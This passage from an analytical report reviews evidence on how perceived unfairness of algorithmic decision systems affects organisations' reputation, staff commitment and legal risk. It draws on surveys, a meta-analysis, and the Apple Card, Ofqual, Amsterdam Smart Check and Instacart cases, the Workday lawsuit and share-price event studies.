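| One point more on | Reputation | Leaving | Protest |
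|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive fairness | 0.31* | −0.05 | −0.35* |
| Procedural fairness | 0.04 | −0.13* | −0.15* |

Higher distributive fairness predicted a better reputation for the organisation (β = 0.37) and less protest (β = −0.30). Higher procedural fairness predicted that people would be less likely to leave or protest (β = −0.14 for both), but it did not predict reputation. The β values are in standard deviations so that outcomes can be compared.

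### How much reputation a point of fairness is worth

Students who scored the algorithm's selection 4 for fairness rated the university's reputation 0.31 points higher, on average, than similar students who scored it 3. Allowing for sampling error, the difference is between 0.22 and 0.41 points. The 0.31-point difference is just over a third of the standard deviation of reputation scores (0.83). At that rate, a one-point difference in reputation would correspond to a difference of more than three points in fairness, which is most of the scale.

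The bank in the earlier example raised perceived fairness by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.47 points on a five-point scale, when it sent a better refusal message. If the German figure applied to banks, and if fairness caused the whole difference, the bank's reputation would rise by about 0.15 points among the people who got the new message. A change that small would be hard to detect without a large survey.

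The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much of the variation in reputation its model explains. The text gives 14.5%, with the two ratings of the algorithm contributing 13 percentage points. A note under the reputation results gives 16.2% and 11.2 points. These two figures also appear under the protest results, so the note is probably a copying error. Either way, the model leaves about 85% of the variation in reputation unexplained.

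The model for leaving explains only 4.4% of the variance. One reason may be that two of the four statements are about avoiding a university after a rejection and don't mention an algorithm, so a student could agree with them however the university had made its decision. Students who thought the human committee was biased were also more inclined to leave a university that used the algorithm. Marcinkowski and colleagues speculate that some of them might prefer a biased process that they could influence. A simpler explanation is that some students suspect every admissions procedure and resent any rejection.

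Marcinkowski and colleagues conclude that a university worried about its reputation should focus on its system's output, because the procedure doesn't seem to matter. Two questions are weak evidence for that. The statement meant to measure distributive fairness contains the word "fair" and refers to "the selection of applicants", which a student could easily read as the whole process. The other statement is only about bias. The result may therefore mean that overall fairness predicts reputation better than the absence of bias does. The survey also doesn't show that procedure matters more than outcome for leaving, because the gap between −0.13 and −0.05 is small enough to be due to chance.

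Everyone answered all the questions in one sitting, so the survey can't show whether perceived fairness improved the university's reputation or whether students who admire modern universities expected their algorithms to be fair. Trust is also one of the four items in the reputation scale, so part of the link between perceived fairness and reputation may just reflect the link between perceived fairness and trust. The students had already been at university for four or five semesters on average. A school-leaver waiting for a decision might react more strongly than a student who already has a place and is only imagining a rejection.

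The sample was recruited at one university, through posters and on campus, and had too many humanities students and no engineers. This could matter because students of mathematics and natural sciences were less inclined to protest or leave. No students rated the reputation of a university that kept its human committee. So although they thought the algorithm was fairer than the committee, the survey doesn't show whether adopting it would make them think better of the university.

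### Attraction to employers and willingness to sue

Most of the other research is about employers, who risk losing good candidates and staff. Acikgoz, Davison and colleagues (2020) studied hiring in *Justice perceptions of artificial intelligence in selection*. Starke and colleagues report that, in this study, people who perceived less procedural and interactional fairness in an AI system were less attracted to the company and less likely to pursue the job. Interactional fairness combines the interpersonal dimension (respect) and the informational dimension (explanation). People who rated interactional fairness low were also more inclined to sue.

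An employer could meet its lawyers' preferred formal fairness metric and still make applicants want to sue by sending them an abrupt rejection. But applicants would need legal grounds, and far more people say they would sue than ever contact a lawyer, so these answers measure anger better than they predict lawsuits.

Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, ran an experiment with employees of a private American university. They emailed more than 13,000 people, and 1,654 completed the survey. The staff knew that personnel policy was going to change, but not how, so they had some reason to take the question personally. Each person read about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs, raises and pay cuts, which the description said many large private universities were considering. In the version each person read, either a "Human Resources Algorithm" or a "Human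 Resources Team" made the decisions, using either numbers, such as hours worked, or qualities, such as leadership and potential.

The staff rated how fair the process was and how they would feel about the university if it adopted that process. The second set of questions measured affective commitment, which is wanting to stay in an organisation rather than needing to.

| Average rating out of 7 | Fairness | Commitment |
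|---|---|---|
| Decided by a team | 3.52 | 3.80 |
| Decided by an algorithm | 3.35 | 3.63 |
| Based on qualities | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| Based on numbers | 3.30 | 3.60 |

Replacing the team with an algorithm lowered staff ratings of fairness and commitment by 0.17 points each. Basing decisions on numbers lowered both ratings more, whether the team or the algorithm made the decision. Newman and colleagues estimate that perceived fairness accounted for between 0.01 and 0.13 points of the drop in commitment. This estimate is imprecise, and it relies on ratings from the same survey. The university never introduced any of the policies, so the study could not test whether less committed staff would have resigned.

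These differences are much smaller than the one in the paper's first experiment, in which 199 crowdworkers read about an unnamed company that was promoting or laying off half its workforce. They rated an algorithm 0.71 points less fair than managers. The crowdworkers read only that the decision took "a variety of factors" into account, whereas the university staff saw examples of the factors, so the two groups were not judging the same thing. Even so, a deployer that relied on the crowdworkers' answers would have expected a reaction about four times as large as its own staff's.

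Newman and colleagues mention an estimate that unfairness costs the technology industry $16 billion a year in staff turnover. That figure covers all unfair treatment, from pay to bullying, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of an unfair algorithm.

Two other studies linked perceived fairness to opinions of an employer. Köchling and Wehner examined how employees react when AI makes decisions about their careers. Perceived fairness and a feeling that the system invaded people's privacy each statistically accounted for part of the effect on how attractive the employer seemed and on intentions to leave. For *Rejected by an AI* (2025), Malin, Fleiß and colleagues asked people to imagine getting a rejection letter and collected 921 responses to descriptions of hiring decisions. A letter that explained the decision raised ratings of the outcome, the process and the treatment. It also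 made people more willing to recommend the employer, whether a recruiter or an AI had decided.

A deployer can send letters like these, and because they were assigned at random, the improvement in both sets of ratings can be attributed to them. But as with trust, the letters may have worked partly by making the employer look competent rather than fair.

### What changes when an algorithm replaces a person

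*A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 365 results from 53 studies with 24,578 participants. In a typical study, half the participants read that a recruiter had made a decision about them, and half read that an algorithm had. A negative correlation means that the algorithm got lower ratings. The figures below come from the version in Moritz's dissertation, which covers the same 53 studies.

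| Reaction | Correlation with an algorithmic decision | 95% confidence interval | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | −0.13 | −0.21 to −0.05 | 14,109 |
| Trust | −0.20 | −0.31 to −0.09 | 5,619 |
| Attractiveness of the organisation | −0.16 | −0.22 to −0.11 | 5,572 |
| Intention to pursue the job | −0.12 | −0.20 to −0.04 | 2,813 |

With groups of equal size, a correlation of −0.16 is equivalent to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. An employer that switches from recruiters to an algorithm can expect applicants to find the organisation somewhat less appealing, at least when they read about it in a survey.

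The meta-analysis compares decision-makers. It doesn't estimate how perceived fairness affects an employer's attractiveness, and it doesn't measure reputation. So although fairness and attractiveness both fall in the table, this doesn't show that unfairness damages reputation. Applicants may also see a company that uses an algorithm as impersonal, and they may hold that against it even if they think its decisions are fair.

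Some arithmetic suggests that this happens. Suppose an algorithm makes an employer less attractive only by making its decisions seem less fair. Then

r (algorithm, attractiveness) = r (algorithm, fairness) × r (fairness, attractiveness)

Some of the damage probably has nothing to do with fairness, and a fairer algorithm wouldn't repair it. If the algorithm affected attractiveness only through fairness, and the two correlate at 0.5, the algorithm's correlation with attractiveness should be −0.13 × 0.5, or about −0.07. The pooled figure is −0.16, and even a perfect correlation between fairness and attractiveness would give only −0.13. This isn't proof, because the −0.13 and −0.16 come from partly different studies, their confidence intervals overlap, and noisy fairness questions would make the −0.13 too small. But the experiment with university staff found the same pattern. The algorithm lowered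 commitment by 0.16 standard deviations and perceived fairness by only 0.11.

Results on fairness also vary a lot between studies. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Moritz reports, about three in ten favour the algorithm, as the result from the German students did. Only about one in ten effects on the employer's attractiveness do. A company could therefore find that applicants rate its algorithm as fairer than its recruiters but still like the company less for using it.

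Keeping a person involved in the decision made reactions to the system less negative but made no detectable difference to reactions to the employer. The correlation between using an algorithm and reactions to the system, such as fairness and trust, was −0.16 when the algorithm decided alone and −0.04 when it only supported a person's decision. For reactions to the employer, the figures were −0.13 and −0.16. These reactions also varied by country. They were negative in the United States (−0.21) and Germany (−0.14), but not in India, where the estimate was 0.13 and could be due to chance. Results for the employer differed between studies that assigned people at random and studies that did not, and Moritz advises caution in interpreting them.

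### Workers who push back

Workers who think an algorithm treats them unfairly may stay in the job and work around it. Some ride-hailing drivers, for example, log off to avoid long trips, turn down badly paid jobs, and swap advice online about how to manipulate the software. Moritz surveyed Americans who said that automated systems managed them at work. Because these respondents deal with such systems every day, their answers are more informative than students' guesses about how they would react to a hypothetical rejection.

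The survey had four waves, five days apart. In the first, 276 people said how much discrimination they had experienced from the system. In the second they said how fairly they expected it to treat them, in the third how fairly it did treat them, and in the fourth how much they resisted it. One statement about resistance was that they deliberately changed their behaviour so that the system wouldn't punish them. Only 124 people completed all four waves, but the analysis also used the others' partial answers.

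Workers who had experienced more discrimination resisted more two weeks later (β = 0.23). Those who rated the system as fairer resisted less (β = −0.27), an association similar in size to the link between distributive fairness and protest among the German students. Moritz concludes that discrimination leads to resistance entirely by lowering people's expectations of fairness and then their ratings of it. The figures don't support "entirely", because multiplying the three steps of that chain gives an effect of 0.04, a quarter of the remaining direct effect of 0.16. The direct effect wasn't statistically significant in a sample of this size, but it may still exist.

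Asking about discrimination first and resistance last helps to establish which came first. Asking about resistance in the first wave too would have helped more, because people who were already gaming the system may have been penalised for it and seen the penalties as discrimination. The answers are also self-reports, and people who wanted to make a good impression reported less resistance.

Deployers can easily miss this kind of reaction, because a driver who declines unprofitable trips doesn't appear in the figures for resignations or complaints. The company may notice only that the software's predictions are getting worse.

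### Blame after something goes wrong

The hiring studies mostly asked people about an algorithm that was working as intended. Research on consumers examines how people react after a company's mistake has harmed somebody. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) found that people are more forgiving of a brand when a marketing algorithm caused the failure than when a person did. They explain this with a theory about how people perceive minds. People think an algorithm has less agency than a person, meaning less capacity to plan and act, so they hold it less responsible for the harm, which makes them more forgiving of the brand.

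In a set of eight experiments, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that this forgiveness shrinks if the algorithm has human characteristics, uses machine learning, does a subjective task or interacts with customers. A hiring model that learns from past decisions and interviews candidates through a chatbot could meet all four conditions. Companies can rely on forgiveness most when they use simple software for routine calculations, but people don't usually worry about those systems.

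People may be similarly lenient about discrimination. Starke and colleagues describe a 2018 study of criminal justice by Wang, in which people thought human decisions were fairer than algorithmic ones but were more willing to accept discriminatory outcomes from an algorithm. These results are compatible because someone can think a decision was unfair without blaming anyone for it. In the experiment by Mok and colleagues, crowdworkers who judged loan predictions punished a biased model more than a biased analyst, but they were rating the predictions and weren't asked what they thought of the lender.

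A company can therefore lose approval by adopting an algorithm and then lose less when the algorithm fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people rate a bank 5.0 out of 7 if its staff decide on loans and 4.6 if an algorithm does. After a report of wrongful refusals, the ratings fall to 3.5 for the bank with human staff and 3.8 for the bank with the algorithm. The bank with the algorithm is rated 0.4 points lower before the report and 0.3 points higher after it. If both banks had the same failure, the one with the algorithm would have the higher average rating only if more than 57% of people heard about it. No study in this literature has measured both effects on the same people, but the example shows how the hiring studies and the consumer studies can both be right. The forgiveness is only relative, since both banks end up with worse ratings than they started with.

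This leniency gives companies a bad incentive. If people get less angry about discrimination by software, a bank has a reason to attribute an unpopular decision to its model even when a manager chose the policy behind it. Advice to managers from consumer research also favours emphasising technology over people. In *When Algorithms Go Bad*, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi recommend that companies publicise technological supervision of their algorithms, because consumers react less negatively to a failure when other technology was checking the system. In Brooks's article *Sorry, Siri*, Srinivasan says a company whose algorithm has human supervisors may be wiser not to advertise them.

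That conflicts with what people seem to want before a failure, since the holiday-rental checks seemed fairer when a civil servant made the decision. A bank that puts a named member of staff in charge of refusals may get better fairness ratings when the system works normally but more of the blame when it fails. The extra blame would be a poor reason to remove the member of staff, who might prevent the failure.

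*Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* (De Freitas, 2025) identifies five attitudes that affect how consumers react when AI fails. People tend to blame the AI first, and after one failure they lose trust in other AI systems too. They blame a company more if it exaggerated what its AI could do, and they judge AI with human characteristics more harshly. They are also outraged if someone programmed the AI to prefer certain groups. The examples include an accident involving one of Cruise's driverless cars, and Tesla's Autopilot. Unlike with a refused loan, everyone can see that something went wrong in a car crash.

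Some of these attitudes would change what a careful lender does. If people who lose trust in one AI system lose trust in others, a competitor's scandal can hurt a bank whose own model is sound. If exaggeration increases blame, a bank takes a risk by advertising "unbiased" lending, because it can't satisfy every formal fairness metric and a journalist could challenge the claim by finding one it fails.

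The outrage over group preferences is the hardest to avoid. A lender might set a lower cut-off for group B so that creditworthy people in both groups have the same chance of a loan, but this means deliberately programming its system to treat the groups differently. A lender with a single cut-off has not done that, even if it rejects far more of the creditworthy applicants in B. If consumers react more to the intention than to the result, the first lender could improve its equalised-odds figures and still be the one that loses customers.

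## What has happened to organisations accused of using unfair algorithms?

People say they would leave, protest against or sue an organisation whose system seems unfair. Four well-documented controversies give some idea of what happens in practice: credit limits on the Apple Card in 2019, exam grades in England in 2020, a welfare model that Amsterdam tested in 2023, and the prices that the grocery delivery company Instacart showed American shoppers in 2025. Three of the four organisations withdrew the system. But none of the official reports gives the number of customers lost, and the strength of the reaction had little to do with how the systems scored on formal fairness metrics.

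### The Apple Card

Apple launched its credit card in August 2019. Its partner, the bank Goldman Sachs, decided who got one and how much they could borrow. On 7 November a technology entrepreneur began complaining on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He blamed sex discrimination and an algorithm that customer service staff couldn't explain. One of Apple's co-founders replied that he had also got much better terms than his wife. Fortune (2019) reported that New York's financial regulator had opened an investigation within two days of the first tweet.

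The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) covers nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. The regulator's regression analysis found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The bank could also give lawful reasons, such as credit score, debt or missed payments, for its decision about everyone who had complained to the regulator. Many complainants believed that spouses who shared finances were entitled to the same terms, but the spouses typically had different credit scores, and in some couples only one was named on the mortgage.

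This analysis does not test for demographic parity, because the bank would still pass if women got lower limits on average due to shorter credit histories. The regulator acknowledges that credit histories reflect past discrimination, and its report does not include the average limit for either sex. The regulator found no violation of fair lending law, which is a narrower conclusion than finding no disparity.

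The complainants mostly objected to how the bank explained its decisions and handled appeals. Nearly all had got credit easily elsewhere and were surprised by Apple's offer. The law required the bank to explain refusals but not low limits, and new customers had to wait six months before they could ask for a higher limit. The regulator thought that a quicker review would have given customers "a greater sense of fair treatment".

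Within days of the tweets, the bank raised both wives' limits to match their husbands' and dropped the six-month wait. Nobody had any group statistics at the time, so perceived unfairness must have caused these changes and the investigation. It is unknown whether Apple or Goldman Sachs lost any customers as a result. More than 70,000 people whom the bank had turned down later joined a programme to help them qualify, so many people still wanted the card.

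### England's exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Schools instead submitted the grade they expected each student to get, and ranked the students within each grade. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, developed a statistical model to adjust these grades using each school's past results and its students' earlier attainment. According to Schools Week, the model lowered about 40% of A-level grades, which universities use for admission. After an outcry, Ofqual told exam boards to give each student the higher of the school's grade and the model's.

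Ofqual had checked in advance whether the gaps between groups were wider than in earlier years. This test is weaker than demographic parity because it accepts existing gaps. Ofqual could not calculate error rates because nobody knew what the students would have scored. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) divides students into three groups of similar size by socio-economic status. The table shows the share of A-level entries with a grade of C or above in the lowest and highest groups.

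| | 2019 exams | Schools' grades, 2020 | Model's grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 72.6% | 85.0% | 74.6% |
| Highest group | 80.3% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
| Gap | 7.7 points | 4.3 points | 6.4 points |

The gap was narrower than in 2019, so the model passed Ofqual's test. But it was wider than the gap in the schools' own grades, so students could truthfully say that the model had lowered poorer students' grades more, although at grade A and above it lowered richer students' results slightly more. Ofqual warned that teachers tend to overestimate disadvantaged students more, which makes the schools' grades a poor baseline. *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level*, a later and more detailed study by Lee, Stringer and Zanini, found no evidence of systematic bias against disadvantaged students in either the model's grades or the final ones.

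The Office for Statistics Regulation, which regulates official statistics in Britain, reviewed the affair. Its *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* calls the belief that poorer students had lost out "a key cause" of the public's dissatisfaction. It also criticises the procedure, in which staff checked few individual results before releasing them. Newspapers found students whose grades were far below their teachers' predictions. A student's grade depended partly on how earlier students at her school had done, which she could not change.

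Disappointment with the grades probably contributed at least as much to the anger at Ofqual's model as perceived unfairness did. A model that lowers two grades in five would cause anger even if everyone thought its method fair. Ofqual's response both removed the model and gave students better results, so we can't tell from it which of the two calmed people down.

Ofqual surveys trust in qualifications every year, which provides unusually good evidence of how long the damage lasted. Ofqual's *Perceptions of AS and A levels, GCSEs, and Applied General qualifications* (2021) reports a late 2020 survey of teachers, parents, students, employers and others. Only 29% agreed that people trusted that year's A-levels and the related AS-levels, compared with 82% for the same qualifications in general. Respondents were judging the whole year, including the cancelled exams and the teachers' grades that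 replaced the model's, so the 29% doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect.

Trust in the qualifications in general barely changed. It was also 82% in the previous survey, according to Education Business' *Ofqual releases latest perceptions of qualifications* (2020). By late 2025 it had risen to 87%, according to Ofqual's *Perceptions of GCSEs, A levels, and Applied General qualifications in England* (2026). Among young people it fell from 86% to 80% after the 2020 results, then recovered to 89%. People seem to have lost trust in one year's grades without changing their opinion of A-levels. However, the surveys measured trust in the qualifications, and Ofqual's reputation may have suffered more. Its chair, Roger Taylor, apologised publicly.

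### Amsterdam's welfare checks

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Investigators can ask for bank statements and visit applicants at home, so being wrongly flagged is a burden. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how journalists tested the model with the city's help. The model used 15 items of information about each applicant and left out gender, nationality and age, but its first version still treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants very differently.

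| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Its data scientists gave some past cases more weight than others until the gap between Western and non-Western nationals almost disappeared.

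The city then piloted the new version on real applications for about three months in 2023, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations without finding many more faulty applications. Amsterdam stopped the pilot that November. It abandoned the project in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

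Welfare recipients had objected long before these results. The city had presented its plan in 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of recipients and their advocates. "We distrusted it from the start," one member recalls in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city cut some variables in response, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that would have applied even if the error rates had been equal.

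Amsterdam went ahead with Smart Check despite the council's opposition, then stopped it because of disappointing figures. This is the only one of the four cases in which formal metrics mattered more than perceptions. Perceptions of earlier systems may still have helped to set the standard that Smart Check had to meet. The developers knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias, and the Dutch government had resigned over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud.

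### Instacart's price tests

Instacart let retailers run price tests through its software. Fortune (2025) reports that Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups found that nearly three in four grocery items had different prices for different shoppers. According to CTV News, some shoppers saw prices up to 23% higher than others for the same item in the same shop at the same time. Instacart had said on its website that shoppers were unaware of the experiments.

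The tests assigned prices at random, and random prices satisfy most group fairness metrics. If half of shoppers see $4.00 for a box of cereal and half see $4.92, men and women will both pay about $4.46 on average. The system also satisfies counterfactual fairness, since changing a shopper's gender would not change the price. An auditor looking for differences between groups would probably have reported no problem. But people objected that two customers with the same basket paid different amounts for no reason, and that nobody had told them.

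On 22 December 2025 Instacart said that item price tests had left some people "questioning the prices they see" and that this was "not okay". CBS News' *Instacart to end AI price tests for retailers following investigation* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company was ending all the tests immediately. Of the four organisations, Instacart came closest to naming perceived unfairness as its reason for withdrawing a system. It had other reasons too, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, had begun asking about the tool, and the Senate Democratic leader had written to the agency about it.

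### Comparing the consequences

| | Disparity between groups | Organisation's response | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Card | None found between men and women with equivalent credit | Raised two limits, ended the six-month wait | State regulator found no unlawful discrimination |
| Exam grades | Narrower gap than in 2019, but wider than in schools' grades at C or above | Replaced the model's grades where schools' grades were higher | Statistics regulator reviewed the models |
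| Smart Check | Against non-Dutch applicants, then against Dutch ones | Stopped the pilot, then the project | Journalists tested the model |
| Instacart | None expected from random prices | Ended the tests | FTC questioned the company |

Smart Check had the clearest disparity of the four systems but caused the least public anger. In the other three cases, people could easily compare their result with a spouse's result, a teacher's prediction or another shopper's receipt. Amsterdam's applicants could see only whether an investigator had contacted them. This pattern fits the idea that people react to what they can see, but four cases chosen for their detailed records can't establish it.

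Lost customers are the hardest consequence to document. A-level students couldn't switch to another exam regulator, and people who need welfare can't apply to another city. Apple's and Instacart's customers could leave, but companies seldom publish how many left because of one controversy. It is also unclear which company would lose them. Advertisements said that Apple, "not a bank", had created the card, so people may have blamed Apple for Goldman Sachs's decisions. Instacart was in the headlines, although retailers such as Costco and Kroger had reportedly been using the tool.

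### Litigation and *Mobley v. Workday*

Legal liability is separate from reputation. The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software is Derek Mobley's case against Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers. Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's AI recommendations discriminated against him and other applicants. According to HR Dive, he is suing under laws on age and disability discrimination and the main federal law on workplace discrimination.

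In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join. People aged 40 or over had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Wiggins Childs (2026), a law firm for the applicants. In January 2026 Workday argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, meaning a neutral practice that harms one group more than another, but the judge let the claims stand. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that Workday also failed to have claims under California law removed in June 2026, and that in July the judge refused to let it appeal immediately. These rulings did not decide whether the software discriminated.

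A disparate-impact case depends on group outcomes rather than on how applicants felt. If a screening tool passes 40% of applicants under 40 and 25% of older ones, the employer could be liable for that gap even if every rejected applicant thought the process was fair. By contrast, the Apple Card caused widespread anger but led to no finding of illegality. Perceptions mainly affect whether people sue, because those who feel fairly treated have little reason to look for a lawyer.

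The defendant may not be the deployer. Workday is paying to defend Mobley's suit, while the employers that used its software made the hiring decisions and could lose applicants over them. Legal risk can also change when public opinion does not. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact theory when they enforce civil rights laws. The order makes a federal investigation less likely but leaves private suits such as Mobley's in place.

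### Estimating the loss from share prices

Economists estimate how much a scandal cost a listed company with an event study. They compare the share's return, its percentage change in price, with the return they would have expected without the news:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share moves with the market. Researchers estimate both from the months before the event. If α is 0 and β is 1.2, the share is expected to fall 1.2% when the market falls 1%. If the share actually falls 4%, the abnormal return is −2.8%. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $280 million.

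A single figure like this is weak evidence. If a share's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2%, it will be 2.8% or more, up or down, on about one ordinary day in six. Researchers therefore average over many companies, and often add up the returns from several days to get a cumulative abnormal return.

The $280 million also includes losses other than reputational harm. If investors expect a $100 million fine and $60 million in lost revenue from switching off the system, $120 million is left for everything else, including customers who leave because they feel cheated or because they now think the company is incompetent.

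Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) says Instacart's share price plummeted in response to the FTC's investigation. Groundwork helped to expose the tests, so it has an interest in showing that they hurt Instacart. Even by its account, investors were reacting to a regulator, so some of the fall would reflect possible penalties rather than reputational harm. A better estimate of that harm would compare the abnormal return on the day the price study came out with the one on the day the FTC's questions became public.

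*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms* (2024) reports an average short-term cumulative abnormal return of −21.04% across five American companies. With so few companies, one very large loss could account for most of that average. Four losses of 4% and one of 90%, for instance, would average about 21%. The estimate also covers AI incidents in general, and a bank's shares could fall after a trading error or fraud unrelated to fairness. No event study seems to have isolated complaints of unfairness yet, including those from 2025 and 2026.

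Studies of share prices would be hard to do. Ofqual and the city of Amsterdam have no shares. A credit card is a small part of Apple's business, so even a serious loss of cardholders might be indistinguishable from ordinary movements in its share price.

### Harm to other organisations

A scandal can also hurt organisations that had no part in it, by discouraging them from using good models of their own. The clearest evidence comes from government. In January 2021, when exams were cancelled again, England's education secretary promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Securing public confidence in algorithms* cites this as a sign that public bodies may avoid statistical models for fear of a backlash, and adds that the risk now feels more real however "right" the algorithm may be.

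The Dutch childcare benefits scandal probably had a similar effect on Smart Check. The tax authorities' victims included nearly 35,000 parents, mostly migrants or the children of migrants. Smart Check's project manager thought the Participation Council would never have approved the model, partly because its members feared another scandal. Advocates for welfare recipients disputed this motive and said they were worried about actual harm. Under both explanations, people judged Smart Check partly on past experience, before it had processed any live applications.

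The study of five financial firms reports an average loss of 21% for the firms and a three-day loss of 0.13% across the industry. A 0.13% loss in an industry worth $1 trillion would be $1.3 billion.

Spillover also distorts the estimated effect on the accused company. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), by the economic consultancy Brattle, warns that event studies can overstate or understate the effect of news that also moves a company's rivals. Suppose a bank's shares fall by 4% after a scandal that also pulls the banking index down by 1%. An analyst who uses that index as the benchmark, with α at 0 and β at 1, would calculate an abnormal return of −3%, because 1% of the fall would be treated as ordinary market movement. If the index instead rose by 1% because customers moved to rivals, the same fall would give an abnormal return of −5%.

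### Why famous cases can't give a rate

The Apple Card case is widely known because a well-connected customer complained and thousands of people read the complaint. A lender whose applicants resent its decisions but don't complain publicly doesn't become a case study. Collections of incidents also miss cases that get no publicity. The OECD builds its AI incident monitor from news articles, so it misses unfair systems that no journalist writes about. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 148 incidents between May and July 2026 and put five of them in a group that covers employment, pricing and profiling. These figures cover only reported incidents, and the number of systems that seemed unfair but caused no incident is unknown.

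Studying only the publicised cases can give a misleading estimate of how often organisations lose customers after seeming unfair. Suppose that 1,000 lenders seem unfair to most of the people they refuse. Newspapers cover ten of them, and eight of those ten lose many customers. If 20 of the other 990 also lose many customers, the true rate is 2.8%. If 300 of them do, it is about 31%. A study of only the ten publicised lenders would find a rate of 80% either way.

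Organisations that cooperate with journalists are also easier to study. Amsterdam handed over its documents immediately and ran the journalists' tests on its own data, whereas Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get similar material in other investigations. France's social security agency told the journalists that it had never audited its model for bias. A reader who knows only the published figures could easily conclude that Amsterdam's model was worse than France's.

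Problems found without a scandal attract little attention. In the year before it published the Apple Card report, New York's regulator found and corrected improper practices at other lenders through routine examinations, including giving staff too much discretion over loans. Such examinations would be a better starting point for estimating a rate. Researchers could take every lender that a regulator examines, survey the applicants each refused, and then count complaints and closed accounts at all of them over the following year.
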